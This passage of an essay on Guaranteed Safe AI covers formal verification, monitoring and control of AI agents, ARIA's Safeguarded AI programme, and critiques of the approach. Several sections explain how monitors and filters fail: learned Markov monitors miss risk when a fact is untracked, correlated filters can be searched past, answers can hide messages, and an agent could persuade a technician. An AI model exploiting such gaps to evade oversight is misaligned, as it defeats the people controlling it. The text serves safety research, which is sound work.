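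Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without predicting exactly what happens. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The water tank's designer made the same trade-off by forbidding the valve to open above level 87 instead of 93, but the loss was easy to calculate in that case. Nobody has yet shown that the virus test would pass enough harmless sequences to be useful.

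A commenter on Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound models of this kind are feasible. In another comment on the reply, someone asks how anyone would build one for human psychology. Ammann largely concedes the second point and does not recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates, because people understand them scientifically and chaotic dynamics do not dominate them.

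Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows an upper bound on the probability of failure. But the definition also allows estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. These are much weaker than a bound, as the wrong answers from ordinary value iteration showed.

Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary experience. But knowing the laws doesn't always make it feasible to compute their consequences. Another participant in the discussion, who agreed with him about the laws, estimated that supercomputers can compute nuclei of only about two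 particles from the basic theory, while an oxygen nucleus has 16.

A further comment in that discussion concerns requirements that are hard to state formally, an especially serious problem for agents on open networks. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows its memory buffers or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to state formally that the program must not trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet through a series of ordinary requests, the programmer would have to describe all those servers, including bugs that nobody has found. Forbidding all outside contact is easy to state, but it makes the agent useless for most of its tasks.

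In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem instead of solving it, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Advocates answer that every safety method relies on assumptions and that theirs at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage if someone can test the assumptions, but otherwise a precise probability may give users more confidence than the evidence supports.

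### How much larger would the model have to be?

The largest models in the experiments described so far were much smaller than a model of an agent with a computer and an internet connection would be.

| Method | Largest model handled |
|---|---|
| Model checking from a hard disk | 3.5 billion states |
| Exact check of a trained neural policy | 1.77 million states |
| Exact check of a language model as a policy | 691 states |
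| Shield that bounds the risk of a whole run | 87,000 states |
| Neural certificate | 4 continuous variables |

A one-kilobyte file can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, and a 1,000-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible versions. Most of these never occur, but an agent with just two plausible actions at each of 100 steps still has about 10³⁰ possible histories.

These histories matter because a language-model agent chooses its next action based on the whole text so far. As with recurrent networks, states that include this memory almost never repeat, so the induced Markov chain becomes a tree that grows with every step.

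Statistical model checking avoids this problem but can take a long time. If each run takes an hour, 100 machines can complete the 26,500 runs needed for an error of 0.01 in about 11 days. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails would take the same machines about 3.4 years, even if no run fails. The agent must not change during that time. The test tasks must also come from the same distribution as the tasks it will be given in use, an assumption that fails if an attacker chooses those tasks.

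The agent also sees only part of the state. It can read a web page, for example, but not the code of the server behind it. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by giving the agent an observation at each step instead of the state. Suppose a robot faces two doors, one leading to the goal and the other to a crash, and either arrangement is equally likely. A sensor names the correct door with probability 0.8, and the robot may consult it as often as it likes, with independent errors. If the sensor has named the left door d times more often than the right, the left door is correct with probability

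4ᵈ / (4ᵈ + 1),

which is 98.5% for d = 3 and 99.9% for d = 5. The model has only a handful of states, but the robot's belief can take infinitely many values. No policy is optimal either, because waiting for a larger lead always improves the odds. In a finite MDP, by contrast, some memoryless policy always attains the maximum.

Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability, or even approximate the maximal probability. A time limit makes the question decidable, but the number of histories to consider can grow exponentially with the limit.

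A model checker can still verify a particular policy with finite memory. If the robot waits for a lead of three, the Markov chain only has to record the current lead and which door is correct. We can also bound the crash risk of every policy by assuming the robot sees the full state, since extra information only gives it more options. This bound may be loose. A robot that has to pick a door without a sensor crashes with probability 0.5 whatever its policy, but in the fully observed model the worst policy always crashes.

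The model must also include users, website operators and other AI agents. Treating their actions as free choices is sound, but if they may do anything, the bound is often useless. If a technician can open the water tank's valve by hand at any time, the maximal probability of a flood is 1, however good the automatic controller is. To get a lower number, the modeller has to assume that no technician opens the valve when the tank is nearly full. That assumption may be reasonable for an ordinary controller, but not for an agent that can send the technician a persuasive message.

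Agents that modify themselves create a further difficulty. Russell and colleagues note that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable. An agent that redesigns itself therefore cannot simply prove that a successor that reasons by the same standards will reason correctly.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

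Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since 2024 through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The original plan was to use frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", which check an AI's outputs before they take effect.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to train specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second phase of applications to physical systems, but let the first-phase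 projects finish. One of those projects interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains.

Ammann has since become director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Ammann's new programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. ARIA adds that progress has refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability matters for the original plan because a gatekeeper doesn't protect against people who run a model without it.

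The programme is now focusing first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A funding call for teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them as a test, was open until 1 July 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and where the money can do most good, so none of this shows that guarantees for general agents are impossible. But the programme has moved towards problems where verification already has a track record. Researchers had earlier proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, and it withstood sustained attacks when used in real systems, including a helicopter. For that proof, they had the complete code and its specification.

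For physical systems, Ammann writes that directly proving a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and proposes neural certificates instead. The certificate experiments described earlier became difficult at four variables, and a national grid has thousands. Better tools may reduce the effort, and certificates for parts of a grid may combine into one for the whole, but this has yet to be demonstrated at that scale.

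### Monitoring an agent with a learned Markov model

When nobody can write a model of an agent in advance, a program can learn one from its recorded behaviour. ProbGuard and AgentGuard, the two monitoring systems for language-model agents mentioned earlier, both use learned Markov models. The basic method has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a few facts to track, such as whether the agent has opened an unknown file. Each combination of answers is one abstract state.
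2. A program counts how often recorded runs moved from one abstract state to another, and turns the counts into transition probabilities.
3. A model checker computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each abstract state.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up its current state and intervenes if the probability is above a threshold.

The second step works as in the PAC methods, so it can also provide confidence intervals. These intervals account for having too few runs, but not for having chosen the wrong facts. Suppose recorded runs reached the state "about to send an email" 1,000 times, and 20 of the emails leaked a password. All 20 leaks came from the 100 cases in which the agent had read a password file. A monitor that does not track this fact assigns a risk of 2% to every email. If it blocks only emails with a risk above 5%, it lets all of them through, including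 those with a risk of 20%. More data makes the 2% estimate more precise but does not help the monitor identify the dangerous emails.

Tracking the missing fact solves this problem, but each extra yes/no fact can double the number of states and leaves fewer observations of each state. Changes in the agent also make the data less relevant. If none of 1,000 emails leaked a password, the risk for the next one is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that it comes from the same agent in the same circumstances. A model update, a new tool or an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page can violate that condition. The monitor can violate it too, because an agent that has to try again after an intervention may do things it never did in the recorded runs.

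A monitor can also check the assumptions of a proof. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simplification has no proven error bound, but Ammann's reply suggests comparing the simulation's predictions with what happens and switching to a backup controller when they diverge. The commenter who called sound models "risible" thought monitoring an excellent idea, but went too far in saying that it would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. The guarantee only covers what happens if φ is true, and a monitor can detect some of the cases in which φ is false, though perhaps not in time to prevent an accident.

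### Narrow components and whole agents

A guarantee is much more plausible for a component that an agent has to act through than for the agent itself. Suppose a language model controls the water tank but can only ask a shield to open or close the valve. The shield's proof does not depend on how the language model works or what text it has been given. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including deliberate attempts to cause a flood, as long as the tank behaves as modelled and the agent has no other way to affect it, such as phoning the technician.

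The simplex architecture in Ammann's reply extends this to controllers that are too complex to verify. A complex controller runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by. Before each step, a program checks whether the system will stay in states that the simple controller can recover from, and if not, it gives the simple controller control. The program only has to look about two steps ahead, which avoids most of the growth in error over long runs. But someone has to prove in advance which states the simple controller can recover from. That is feasible for a tank or an aircraft, but it is hard to see what a recoverable state would be once an agent has published a secret or sent money to a stranger.

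For an agent that only answers questions, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is both correct and the only correct one. The agent can then only give that answer or refuse, so it cannot hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. This is a strong guarantee for some mathematical and engineering problems, but it doesn't work for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an email or a business plan.

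Verified components can also be combined, and Russell and colleagues hope that guarantees for the parts of an AI system will add up to a guarantee for the whole. This requires knowing how the parts interact. If two filters each miss 1% of malicious inputs and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.01%. But two filters built on similar language models may miss the same inputs, in which case the second adds nothing. An attacker who searches for such inputs can get through far more than 1% of the time.

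A firewall can likewise guarantee that an agent contacts only permitted servers, but guaranteeing that its messages to those servers do no harm would again require a model of the recipients and a formal definition of harm.
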